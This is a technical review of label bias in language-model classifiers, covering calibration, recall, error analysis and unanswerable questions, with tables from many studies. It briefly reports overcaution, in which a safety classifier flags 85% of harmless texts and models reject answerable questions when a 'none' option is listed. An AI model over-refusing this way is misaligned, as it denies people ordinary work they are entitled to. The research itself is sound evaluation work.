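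Even the best model reached an F1 of only 0.57, so the models that did well did so only relative to the others. The uncertainty measure compares how well a model's probabilities fit an annotator's label with how well they fit the majority label, so the difference is zero whenever the annotator agrees with the majority. This is a weakness, because a group that disagrees unusually often or rarely will stand out regardless of the model's confidence. On the other dataset, non-white men had the lowest divergence for 10 of the 11 models.

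Low confidence in a correct answer doesn't affect a user who always takes the top label, but it becomes harmful when a user keeps only confident answers. In Dong and colleagues' voter file, this filtering worsened the undercount of African-American voters.

### Patterns across models and in single models

Confidence can also be more informative in some subjects than in others. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models 1,500 exam questions in six subject areas and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. The study measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless for finding errors.

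Confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones in applied and professional subjects, with an average score of 0.750 across models, and did so least well in formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Accuracy does not explain this order, since the applied questions had the lowest average accuracy of the six areas, at 82.8%.

The pattern held up when Cacioli repeatedly resampled the questions, but the profiles of individual models did not. A model's profile on one half of the questions typically had a correlation of only 0.16 with its profile on the other half. Accurate models make few errors, so some results rested on as few as two wrong answers. A ranking of subjects for one model may therefore be mostly noise, even when the average over 33 models is reliable.

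Large differences between subjects within a model can still be real. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, and the margins of error for those two scores do not overlap. Someone who saw only the overall score would not know that the model's confidence was no better than chance on natural science questions.

Some apparent skews come from the measuring software. The first version of the atlas described OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as having an unusual profile, with confidence that barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli later found that 980 of its 1,500 confidence values were a default of 50 that the software inserted when it could not find a number in the model's reply. On the 518 answers with real confidence values, the model scored 0.800, among the best in the study.

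## Whether accuracy and bias rise together

Full coupling requires that one preference cause both a model's high accuracy and its neglect of some categories. Researchers can look for this by comparing categories within one test, comparing models, or changing the label prior. Only changing the prior can show whether it causes the accuracy and bias, since the comparisons show only whether the two occur together.

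### Across categories

In Lin and You's news test, Llama-2-13B missed most technology stories. The results show how often the model predicted each category and how well it did on each.

| Category | Predicted-share ratio | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.77 | 97% | 55% |
| Sports | 1.06 | 98% | 93% |
| World | 1.00 | 85% | 85% |
| Technology | 0.20 | 19% | 96% |

Recall was much higher for the categories the model predicted often, as the coupling argument implies, but part of this pattern is arithmetic. Recall equals precision multiplied by the predicted-share ratio, and precision cannot exceed 100%, so a category with a ratio of 0.20 cannot have a recall above 20%, whatever the reason for the low ratio. A correlation between recall and predicted share is therefore weak evidence of a common cause.

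High recall can also have different causes. Business and sports have almost the same recall, but 45% of the stories that the model labelled "business" belonged in other categories, compared with 7% for "sports". The model seems biased towards "business", whereas sports stories may just be easy to recognise.

The solved examples in the prompt don't explain the pattern either. Lin and You ran the test with three different sets of five examples. In each set, technology was the most common label or tied for most common, and it always came last, the position that favoured a label in GPT-3. It still had the lowest recall every time, between 42% and 59%, while sports stayed near 99%.

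Differences in difficulty can produce large accuracy gaps even when a model has no prior preference for one label. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) trained one image classifier to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, which it did almost perfectly, and another to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores, which it did less well. They then merged the two tasks into one with two labels, each covering equal numbers of images from an easy category and a hard one. The accuracy gap between easy and hard images was wider than when each pair had its own classifier. Because both labels included easy and hard images, a preference for one label is unlikely to have caused this.

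Bell and Sagun also report that the effect was stronger in the kinds of model that people usually choose for their high average accuracy. Because training favours easy items, a model can neglect hard ones and still score well overall. This is hard to rule out by inspecting the data, since the ranking of category pairs from easy to hard varied between models, and the distance between the average images of two categories explained almost none of the variation in difficulty.

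Categories also differ in how varied their items are. *Anna Karenina Strikes Again* (Gurin Schleifer, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues, 2024) studied 669 Israeli students' answers to two biology questions, one of which asked why smokers find exercise difficult. Experts had sorted the answers to each question into six or seven groups, one for correct answers and the rest for different patterns of error. The researchers used AlephBERT, a small Hebrew language model, to turn each answer into a vector. A standard clustering program then grouped similar vectors without using the experts' groups.

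On the smoking question, the cluster that best matched the correct answers contained 78% of them. The cluster that best matched the most serious errors contained only 44% of those errors, although the experts' two groups were about the same size (131 and 126 answers). The cluster for correct answers was also too large, with 210 answers.

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues found that correct answers closely resembled one another, while wrong answers varied more as the errors became more serious. Wrong answers tended to be closer to correct answers than to other wrong answers with the same error. The program had no label names and so no label prior, yet it recovered one group well, made it too big and scattered the others. The researchers tested only one small model in one language, and they warn against assuming that larger models behave the same way.

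Poor human labels are another possible cause of low recall. If a fifth of the items that people labelled C really belong to A, a perfect classifier would have a recall of only 80% on C. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who developed the CAP training method, list sample size, label quality and predictability as separate ways in which categories differ. They show for a simple classifier and bell-curve data that achieving the best balanced accuracy requires adjusting for such differences, not just for how common each category is.

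### Across models

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an early study, found that more accurate models were also more biased. It tested belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. For example, all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, but it does not follow that some diamonds are transparent. A model with belief bias may accept the argument anyway because the conclusion is believable.

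They compared arguments like this with arguments of the same form about invented things, such as "zint" and "thade". The bias score is the difference between the two sets in how often a model gives a target answer, so rates of 90% and 70% give a score of 0.20. The table shows the scores for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Score on valid arguments | Score on invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (pretrained only) | 0.00 | 0.04 |
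| DaVinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 (also trained on human feedback) | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Accuracy rose along with the bias scores across the three DaVinci models. GPT-4 was an exception, with the highest accuracy of the four models (84%) but less belief bias than either tuned DaVinci model. However, it was more prone than DaVinci-003 to the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third option changes the choice between the other two.

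Given how the bias score works, one would expect it to rise and then fall. A model that ignores the content of the arguments scores zero, and so does a model that always reasons correctly. Belief bias can appear only between these extremes, when a model can process the content but cannot yet judge the logic reliably. Accuracy and bias could therefore rise together in early models even if the bias contributed nothing to the accuracy.

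The belief bias score can also fall because a model's logic is worse. The larger of two Flan-T5 models had a lower score on invalid arguments than the smaller one, but Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to its accepting more invalid arguments about invented things, which hid its belief bias.

All these models are long out of date. Belief bias also differs from a label prior, because it depends on the content of each argument.

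More recent work has found a bias that grows with model size. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models allocate tasks among invented demographic groups that did not differ. The models came to treat the groups differently and divided the tasks less fairly than human participants did. Newer and larger models divided them even less fairly. In people, such biases can arise when someone tries too few alternatives and lets early results shape their view of a whole group. Most attempts to reduce the bias had little effect, but explicitly rewarding the models for exploring reduced it reliably.

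This is evidence that greater capability does not remove bias, but not that bias improves accuracy. The groups did not differ, so favouring one for a task could not have improved the allocation. Size and release date are also only rough proxies for accuracy.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) directly compares task performance with fairness across eight models and 12 datasets. One dataset, BiasMedQA, contains medical exam questions with added cues that could trigger a cognitive bias. The table gives five models' accuracy on the original questions and the average change in accuracy after adding the cues.

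| Model | Original accuracy | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92.5% | 1.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.3% | 4.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 14.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 5.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.7% | 4.26 |

The most accurate model changed least, and the one with middling accuracy changed most. Five models are too few to establish that bias rises and then falls as accuracy increases, but the figures don't support a rule that more accurate models are more biased.

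Results on cases from the European Court of Human Rights seem to support the rule that accuracy and bias rise together. The Llama models had macro-F1 scores of 12% to 25%, and their performance differed between groups by 1.3 to 1.7 points. The commercial models scored 46% to 60%, with differences of 5 to 7 points. Mekky and colleagues suggest that better legal reasoning may make models more sensitive to demographic details.

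A simpler explanation is that a model with a very low score has little room for differences between groups. The differences were between 5% and 14% of the models' own scores for the Llama models and between 8% and 15% for the commercial ones. These ranges overlap, so low scores may explain much of the weaker models' apparent advantage.

Model size had no consistent effect on fairness in this study. In applications where Mekky and colleagues consider errors most harmful, such as medicine and hiring, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all scored about 46 out of 100 for fairness. In applications where they consider errors moderately harmful, such as education and translation, the models scored 38, 46 and 27, respectively.

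### Controlling for accuracy

Researchers usually calculate accuracy and bias from the same set of errors, so the two can move together for purely statistical reasons. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) shows how large this problem can be in image recognition. The study compared people with neural networks on distorted pictures from 16 categories and measured how one-sided each system's confusions were. A network that often mistakes cats for dogs but rarely dogs for cats has one-sided confusions.

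The researchers then tested whether one-sidedness was related to efficiency, meaning how much information a system's answers keep about the true categories at each level of error. In the largest group of networks, the correlation was −0.73, so the more one-sided networks appeared much less efficient. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the relationship became positive. For people and three standard networks, no reliable relationship remained.

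Another measure, of how abruptly performance breaks down as information is lost, had a correlation of 0.72 with one-sidedness in the largest group. No reliable relationship survived the control for accuracy in any group. (The other groups had far less data, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.)

The same problem affects any comparison of two quantities that both depend on how many errors a system makes. This includes comparisons of accuracy and label bias, although Caglar and colleagues were not testing whether those two rise together.

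Their results also show that equal accuracy does not imply equal bias. The three standard networks were about as accurate as people, but their confusions were more one-sided. Networks trained on certain kinds of distortion were more accurate than people, and their confusions were about as one-sided overall.

### Changing the prior on purpose

Lin and You's correction provides more direct evidence because it changes only the label prior. Before the correction, recall in the news test differed by 13, 12, 66, 1, 79 and 78 points between the six pairs of categories. COBias, the average of these differences, was therefore 41.5.

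The correction multiplies each label's probability by a fixed weight. Suppose a story gets 0.75 for "business" and 0.25 for "technology". With weights of 0.2 for "business" and 1 for "technology", the products are 0.15 and 0.25, and the answer changes to "technology". These weights raise the log-odds of "technology" over "business" by ln 5, or about 1.6, on every story, which is the same as changing b in the two-category example.

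Lin and You choose the weights using labelled examples, by minimising

error rate + β × COBias − τ × agreement

Agreement here measures how strongly each predicted label is statistically associated with the matching true label, and β and τ set the importance of each term. With 30 possible weights for each of 14 labels, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations, too many to try. The search therefore changes one weight at a time and keeps any change that improves the result. It also accepts some changes that make the result worse, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution. The search took between 3 and 43 minutes, depending on the task.

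They tested three models on seven tasks, with one solved example in each prompt. On average, COBias fell from about 43 points to 16, and accuracy rose from about 52% to 64%. The table shows the results for Llama-2-13B.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | COBias before | COBias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 labels) | 79.9% | 87.9% | 28.3 | 6.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries (14) | 88.6% | 93.4% | 16.2 | 7.7 |
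| Sentiment (5) | 44.9% | 48.3% | 53.1 | 18.7 |
| Question types (6) | 68.5% | 77.1% | 35.9 | 14.2 |
| Whether one text follows from another (2) | 71.5% | 74.3% | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Drug interactions (5) | 7.2% | 40.4% | 45.6 | 7.5 |
| Medical research questions (3) | 55.1% | 63.1% | 61.2 | 41.1 |

(The news figures are averages over three prompts, so they differ from those for the single test above.)

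An expanded version of the paper includes a Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters. The correction reduced its COBias from 31.8 to 17.3 and raised its accuracy by 7 points. Across all the models in that version, average COBias fell 61% to 14.7, and average accuracy rose 18% in relative terms to 67.6%.

Removing most of the skew raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy on every task, whereas accuracy should have fallen if it depended on the skew. In the single news test, the corrected model classified 805 more technology stories correctly and 139 fewer business stories, while the other two categories hardly changed. The preference for "business" had produced some right answers but prevented almost six times as many.

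Base rates predict this for the news stories, which were split almost evenly. On drug interactions, the model's original accuracy was 7.2%, well below the 20% expected from picking one of five labels at random. A strong preference for the wrong labels could explain this.

Accuracy and unevenness can also fall together, but this does not show that one depends on the other. Lin and You asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to reason step by step before answering. COBias fell by an average of 8 points and accuracy by 18. They found that the model often failed to give a usable label, which made the probabilities noisier. A model that picks labels at random has the same expected recall for every category, so noise can lower COBias while making the classifier worse.

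Changing the prior did not remove all the unevenness between categories, so a single label prior cannot explain all of it. Lin and You's follow-up, *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (2025), adds corrections for individual items because fixed weights for each label were not enough to help some weak categories.

### Which forms of the claim survive

Lin and You's results rule out the claim that a model must neglect some categories to be accurate. The weaker claim that more accurate models tend to be more biased has no consistent support, because the direction of the relationship changes with the task and the measure.

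The claim that accuracy and bias rise together holds in one form, for pairs of easily confused categories. The 139 business stories and 805 technology stories show both effects of the same preference. This coupling doesn't imply that the preference raises overall accuracy.

A preference can raise overall accuracy when some categories are more common than others, as in the 90:10 example. One of Lin and You's tests used the medical research questions, which have the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe", with "maybe" by far the rarest. With five solved examples in the prompt, the correction cut COBias from 52.2 to 9.6 but also lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 59.9%, so the uneven recall had evidently been raising the overall score.

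When Lin and You chose the correction weights only for accuracy, average accuracy across the seven tasks rose from 59% to over 75%, and COBias fell by 13 points. When they also chose the weights to reduce COBias, it fell by 30 points, but accuracy rose by only 8. The original priors were poor enough that a correction could improve both at once, but beyond a certain point, making recall more even lowered accuracy.

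## What ordinary error analysis sees and misses

Developers use error analysis to find where a classifier goes wrong. They start with the answers that disagree with the reference labels, which are usually chosen by people and which the test treats as correct. This easily catches a category that the model never predicts, but it misses problems that produce no disagreement.

### The usual procedure

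A developer runs the classifier on labelled items, collects the wrong answers and sorts them by type. The main tool is the confusion matrix, a table like the one in the 1,000-item example, with a row for each true category and a column for each predicted one. The developer may also compare accuracy between subgroups, such as short and long messages. Then they try to fix the largest group of errors and run the test again.

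*From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) automates much of this for language models that choose from long lists of labels. A program uses the confusion matrix to find pairs of labels that the model often mixes up, writes rules for telling each pair apart, and adds the relevant rules to the prompt. Because the rules come from the model's errors, a pair of labels with no recorded errors gets no rule.

This procedure easily detects exclusion. In the 1,000-item example, the column for C is empty and C items account for 50 of the 96 errors. Recall for each category also shows the exclusion, and the coupling argument can add only a possible explanation for it.

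Fixing the largest group of errors first can leave a small category neglected for a long time. If a test contains ten items from a rare category and the model misses all ten, those errors rank below 60 confusions between two common categories. Sorting categories by recall instead of number of errors avoids this.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

When developers compare accuracy between subgroups, every wrong answer counts the same. *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example of two models that guess people's occupations from pictures. Both correctly identify about 77% of doctors of each sex. Comparing accuracy by subgroup would therefore miss that one model makes similar mistakes for men and women, while the other mostly mistakes female doctors for nurses and male doctors for surgeons.

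Their measure, SkewSize, starts with a separate table for each true category, with subgroups as rows and predicted labels as columns. Cramér's V, a standard statistic, then measures how strongly the predicted label depends on the subgroup, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The results table shows some results for BLIP2-FlanT5, a model that answers questions about images. The accuracy gap is the difference between overall accuracy and accuracy on the gender for which the model did worse.

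| True occupation | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Dependence on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinarian | 79.1% | 0.1 points | 0.15 |
| Writer | 80.2% | 0.6 points | 0.26 |
| Doctor | 90.3% | 7.3 points | 0.29 |
| Nurse | 51.7% | 35.8 points | 0.73 |

For writers, accuracy was almost equal across genders, but the predicted occupation still depended on gender. The effect is small on the researchers' scale, where 0.1 to 0.3 is small and above 0.5 is large. The pictures were computer-generated and the model could answer in any words, so the results may not apply to text classification with a fixed label set.

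Separate confusion matrices for each subgroup already contain this information. Albuquerque and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that a common fairness measure calculated from these matrices would flag "nurse" and "surgeon", whereas the items the model treats differently are doctors.

SkewSize combines the values for all categories into one number, their statistical skewness, which describes how lopsided their distribution is. Skewness does not change when every value rises by the same amount, so a model with values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 gets the same SkewSize as one with 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, although the second is far more biased. The values for individual categories are therefore more informative than SkewSize.

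These comparisons require the developer to know which subgroups matter. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, describe a way to search for them. They train a simple second program, the auditor, to use each item's features to predict the difference between the classifier's probability and the true answer. If the auditor succeeds on new data, the classifier's errors follow a pattern. In tests that included classifying faces by gender and predicting income, correcting these patterns improved accuracy for minority groups even when the auditor had no direct information about group membership.

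The auditor works with probabilities, so it can also detect a group of items that get the right label with too little confidence. It still needs a labelled sample and features related to the affected group.

### Right answers with the wrong support

Error analysis leaves out correct answers, including those that depend on conditions that will not hold elsewhere. In the two-category example, a prior that matched the 90:10 mix corrected 127 A items in every 1,000. A list of errors cannot be used to tell those answers from ones the model reached from the evidence alone, and many of the 127 would matter if the mix changed.

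In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) examined something similar for individual words. They fine-tuned five older language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the three words that most influenced it were also among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data.

On news topics, 92% to 97% of predictions relied on shortcuts, yet the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.01 for every model. On hate speech, the models used shortcuts about as often, but their calibration errors were between 0.36 and 0.48. A low calibration error therefore showed that the shortcuts worked on that test, but it was not evidence that the models avoided using them.

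The definition of a shortcut is broad enough to include "awesome" in a positive review, which most readers would call evidence. Bihani and Rayz accept that words such as "President" can genuinely indicate a world news story, but argue that the models rely too heavily on them. In one case, a model labelled a report about the United States seeking better ties with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business news when the reference label was world news.

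Bihani and Rayz also conclude that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their results are mixed. When classifying questions by type, BERT used shortcuts the most (97.4%) and had by far the worst calibration error (0.39). There is firmer evidence that a model can be well calibrated and still rely heavily on a few words.

When several labels apply, a correct answer can also hide a neglected label. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested Jev and two similar models, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. One question asked whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin was older, and the models had to choose every passage that supported the answer. Two of the ten passages were needed, one with each player's date of birth. All three models gave more than 90% of the probability to Rubin's passage and less than 10% to Sharapova's. A test that scored only the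 top choice would count this as correct.

Across three datasets, the most probable correct choice got on average 55 to 74 percentage points more probability than the least probable correct one. The models still ranked every correct choice above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of the lists. But in 28% to 50% of those lists, at least one correct choice got less than an even share of the probability.

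The probabilities have to add up to 100%, but two correct choices could each get 50%. Differences in relevance could explain some of the imbalance, so Munot also gave the models lists of five copies of one correct choice, which can't differ in relevance. The most probable copy still got 17 to 79 percentage points more than the least probable.

### Calibration errors lost in an average

An average calibration score can hide miscalibration within a category. Opposite errors in two categories can cancel, as in the example in the first section, and many easy cases can dilute the errors on the rest.

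Dilution made the calibration error look much smaller in Munot's results. When the models answered a separate yes-or-no question about each choice, their calibration error was between 3 and 9 percentage points. But 46% to 78% of the answers gave "yes" a probability of 0.1 or less, and nearly all of these were about plainly wrong choices. Without these low-probability answers, the calibration error was 8 to 18 points.

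If 60% of answers are easy and off by 1 point, and the other 40% are off by 13, the average error is 5.8 points, less than half the error on the answers where the model's judgement matters most. This dilution could be worse for a classifier with 77 labels, because 76 of them are usually wrong for any message. Munot grouped answers by probability, not by category, so the study demonstrates dilution but does not test whether errors cancel between categories.

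### Categories missing from the label set

A confusion matrix has no row for a category that is missing from the label set. If a bank's list of topics has no entry for cryptocurrency, people who label test messages from that list will give a message about cryptocurrency the nearest available topic. If the model chooses that topic too, its answer counts as correct. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) notes that many text classifiers are still built on the assumption that every item belongs to a known category.

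*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (Xu et al., 2024) tests models in this situation by removing the correct answer. The tasks included four-option questions about children's stories and sorting bank messages into 77 possible topics. The researchers either listed "none-of-them" as an option, allowed it in the instructions, or gave no hint. Without a hint, a response counted as correct if it objected to the options or supplied the missing answer. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and four human volunteers were right.

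| Task | Who answered | Correct answer present | Removed, "none" listed | Removed, "none" in instructions | Removed, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-4o | 98.7% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 41.3% |
| Stories | Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 49.8% | 62.2% | 60.3% |
| Stories | People | 100% | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| Bank messages | GPT-4o | 69.4% | 1.8% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Bank messages | Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 0.9% | 5.3% | 2.0% |

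The models' near-perfect scores on the stories did not show whether they could recognise that every option was wrong. The results for bank messages are harder to interpret because the 77 topics are closely related and another topic may nearly fit. Xu and colleagues did not test people on that task, so there is no human score for comparison.

Newer models still make the same mistake, though less often. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and said that a wrong choice would lose them a point but abstaining would not. They also looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly in all three earlier runs, where ignorance is an unlikely explanation for a wrong choice.

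| Model | Accuracy with the correct option | Chose a wrong option after removal | Same, on questions always solved before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Models may do better in mathematics because they can work out the answer and check whether it is listed. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Telling the models that there might be no valid option helped more. Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on questions it had always solved was 9.1% with this instruction and 31.2% with only the penalty.

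Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they answer questions that have no correct option. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave models groups of five questions about a passage, with all the options in one shared list, and removed two of the five correct answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were both right on about 75% of the questions that still had an answer, but Flash answered 28% of the unanswerable questions and Flash-Lite answered 70%. The models had to respond without extended reasoning, which may have made the task harder.

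Adding a "none of these" option can make models wrongly reject answerable questions. When Eltahir and colleagues returned to ordinary multiple-choice questions and listed that option, Flash-Lite answered only 24% of the unanswerable questions, but it also rejected 16% of the answerable ones, up from 5%. Ten of the eleven models rejected more answerable questions in this format. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) reports a similar problem with images. Implausible options made models reject the whole list more readily, but not more selectively.

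Models can also neglect the option "None of the above." In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open models on questions where "None of the above" was correct and the other options were one famous name and two obscure ones. The models chose "None of the above" 11% of the time and the famous name 34%. The two obscure names must have shared the remaining 55%, an average of 27.5% each, which is also more than the correct answer received, so fame explains only part of the result. Models also differed widely from one another. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B chose "None of the above" 3.2% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose it 68.6% of the time.

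Reviewing low-confidence answers may not catch these errors. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that removing the right answer hardly lowered the confidence of six models that answer questions about videos. In Munot's tests, Jev and d1 had an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87 on lists with no correct choice.

A well-described catch-all category can work well, however. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) gave a classifier an "Out of scope" label for texts "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit". The classifier correctly applied the label to 891 of 1,000 customer requests that belonged to no listed category, and wrongly applied it to only 96 of 4,500 that did belong. The test could measure this because it included requests from outside the list, which an ordinary test set lacks.

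These studies show that models tend to choose from whatever list they get. If the person who wrote the list left out a real category, a model's failure to choose that category is not evidence of a label prior against it.

### Reference labels with the same skew

Error analysis also assumes that the reference labels are right. If the people who chose them made the same mistakes as the model, those mistakes count as correct answers.

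Suppose 100 items truly belong to C, and the model labels 30 of them C and 70 A. The annotators mislabel 40 of the 100 as A. If the model also labelled those 40 A, the test contains 60 items marked C, and the model labels 30 of them correctly. Its measured recall is then 50%, but its true recall is 30%. If the annotators' mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the model would label about 18 of the 60 correctly, and measured recall would still be about 30%. The overlap between the mistakes is therefore what inflates measured recall on C.

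Label errors that a model does not share can make it look worse than it is. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), language models' measured scores rose and their ranking changed after experts helped correct the labels in several test sets. *Agentic Clustering* found five requests to change the name on a credit card account that had been labeled as requests to change a PIN. A classifier that answered "Out of scope" was arguably right, but the test counted it as wrong.

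Asking more reviewers does not help if they share the same bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse this problem for teams of human and machine annotators. For example, an annotator may prefer the longer of two answers because of its length, and a language model checking the choice may approve it for the same reason.

A simple case of their model shows how agreement can mislead. Suppose an unbiased reviewer approves 73% of correct labels and 27% of wrong ones (log-odds of +1 and −1). If a shared bias adds 2 to the log-odds of approving a certain wrong label, reviewers will also approve that label 73% of the time. Repeating the review then can't distinguish it from a correct label unaffected by bias.

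Someone who ignored the bias would become more confident with each round. Seven approvals and three rejections would raise even odds to about 55 to 1 in favour of the label. Yang and colleagues prove that, if the shared bias is strong enough, someone calculating this way approaches certainty in a wrong label as the reviews continue.

Their data include a case close to this. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, later judgements supported 68.8% of correct initial choices and 68.5% of wrong ones, so agreement gave almost no indication of whether a choice was correct. On another dataset, later judgements supported correct labels 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so repeated review is sometimes useful.

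Yang and colleagues also tested a procedure that estimates whether a shared bias is present and decides when to seek a different kind of check. It made no errors on 40 factual claims, but neither did four of the seven alternatives tested. The reviewers were all language models, and the researchers planted the bias by giving them the same background text. The test therefore does not measure how often human labels share a model's skew.

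One claim was that *The Hobbit* had not been published on 21 September 1937. The initial label of "false" was correct, but the background text gave the publication date as 22 September. Two language models relied on that text and supported the claim, and the second replaced the correct label with a wrong one. The procedure then estimated a 76% chance that the new label was right, but still sent the claim for another check. A third model, which searched for its own evidence without access to the background text, restored the correct label.

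## How to test a classifier for the skew

Testing a classifier for accuracy-bias coupling requires items with trusted labels, the model's answer to each item and, ideally, the probabilities behind those answers. Four measures describe how the model treats each category. Changing the test items, the labels and the prior then helps show whether low recall comes from a preference, difficulty or chance.

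### Four measures

For a category k, let n be the number of test items that belong to k, m the number that the model labels k, and h the number that it labels k correctly. Two of the measures need only these counts:

recall = h / n

predicted-share ratio = m / n

In the 1,000-item example, they have the following values.

| Category | Items (n) | Labelled (m) | Correct (h) | Recall | Predicted-share ratio |
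|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 849 | 784 | 98% | 1.06 |
| B | 150 | 151 | 120 | 80% | 1.01 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.00 |

B's ratio is almost exactly 1 because the model misses 30 of the B items but labels 31 other items B.

The other two measures need probabilities. Let p(k) be the probability that the model gives category k on an item. Then

average probability on the true category = (sum of p(k) over the items that belong to k) / n

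The calibration error of k adapts the expected calibration error from the pronoun study to a single category. The tester sorts all the test items, whatever their true category, into bands by p(k), such as 0 to 0.1, and finds the gap between each band's average p(k) and the share of its items that belong to k:

calibration error = Σ (items in band / all items) × |share of k in band − average p(k) in band|

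*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) uses the term "class-wise calibrated" for a model with no such gaps in any category. The static calibration error, used in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), averages the gaps over all categories, so it can hide a large gap in one of them.

As in the pronoun study, a calibration error calculated only on a category's own items partly measures recall. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, and calculated calibration error separately for the harmful and harmless texts. Llama 3.1 8B's error was 0.030 on the harmful texts and 0.730 on the harmless ones, 85% of which it had flagged.

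A rare category has a small calibration error even when the model gives it no probability on any item. If category C makes up 5% of the test items, such a model's calibration error for C is only 0.05. Dividing the error by C's share of the items gives 1, which makes the problem obvious.

### Identical labels, different probabilities

Suppose two models both produce the labels in the 1,000-item example. On the 50 C items, one, a near-miss model, gives C an average probability of 0.40, and the other, an excluding model, gives it 0.01. A typical C item that both models label A might look like this:

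| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Excluding | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two models have the same confusion matrix, so they have the same accuracy, recalls and predicted-share ratios. Multiplying C's probability by 1.2 would make the near-miss model answer C, but the same change in the excluding model's answer would take a factor of more than 98.

A calibrated model's average p(C) on C items is at least C's share of the test, here 0.05, apart from sampling error. In a calibrated model, a fraction p of the items with p(C) = p belong to C, so the average of p(C) over the C items is the average of p² over all items divided by the average of p. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so this ratio is at least the average of p, which equals C's share. The excluding model averages 0.01 on C items, so it is miscalibrated.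 The near-miss model's average of 0.40 may be correct if C items are that hard to recognise.

The excluding model may still recognise C. If it gives C a probability of 0.01 on C items and 0.00001 on everything else, a large enough weight on C would recover most C items while misclassifying few others. To check this, a tester can calculate the chance that a randomly chosen C item gets a higher p(C) than a randomly chosen item from another category. This ranking score is 1 when the model separates C perfectly and 0.5 when its probabilities give no information about C. Multiplying C's probability by a weight and rescaling doesn't change the score, because the items stay in the same order.

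Calibration can't replace the ranking score. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out that a model that gives every item the base rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between items. In the 1,000-item example, such a model would give C a probability of 0.05 for every item and never predict it.

### Reading a model's confidence

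The most direct way to get probabilities is to read them from the model's output. In *Beveridge*, Jothi (2026) gives each option a letter, reads the model's scores for the valid letters at the point where the answer begins, and converts those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Using letters avoids the problem of label names that differ in length, although a model may still be biased toward a particular letter or position.

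If the output probabilities are hidden, a tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers. With ten answers for each of the 50 C items, the near-miss model should answer C about 200 times in 500 and the excluding model about 5 times. Ten answers to a single item are less informative. If the probability of C is 0.01, they will contain no C about 90% of the time, and the tester can't then distinguish 0.01 from zero.

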